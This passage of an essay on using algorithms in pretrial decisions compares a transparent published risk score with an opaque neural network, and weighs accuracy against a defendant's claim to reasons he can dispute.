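If the network is trained judgment without a trained person, the state should treat it like a new, unlicensed assessor. The state would test it on fresh cases, use it only for defendants similar to those in the tests, and have a named judge give her own reasons for each decision. These precautions are sensible, but they require a distrustful public to trust the judge as well.

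The judge would also have to decide what to do when the two systems disagree. The score and the network are each wrong about 300 of the 1,000 defendants, and if these are different people, the systems will disagree about 600. A judge who wanted to replace her own reasons with a system's verdict couldn't choose between them by their overall records, which are equal. Under Lange's rule, a conflict between two equally reliable systems is a reason to withhold deference, so she would use her own judgment in those 600 cases. If both systems were wrong about the same 300 people, comparing their predictions wouldn't reveal the errors.

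If the published score and the network are equally accurate, this public should prefer the score, because anyone can check it. The choice is harder if the network is right about 750 of every thousand defendants and the score about 700. Keeping the score would then mean 50 more wrong predictions per thousand, some about people who would have come back to court and some about people who would not. Most cancer patients would probably accept an opaque system for that gain in accuracy, since they care more about a correct diagnosis than about being able to dispute it. A defendant facing jail has a stronger claim to a reason he can dispute. Before asking him to give that up, the state could add a few more facts to the published score and see how much of the accuracy gap remains.
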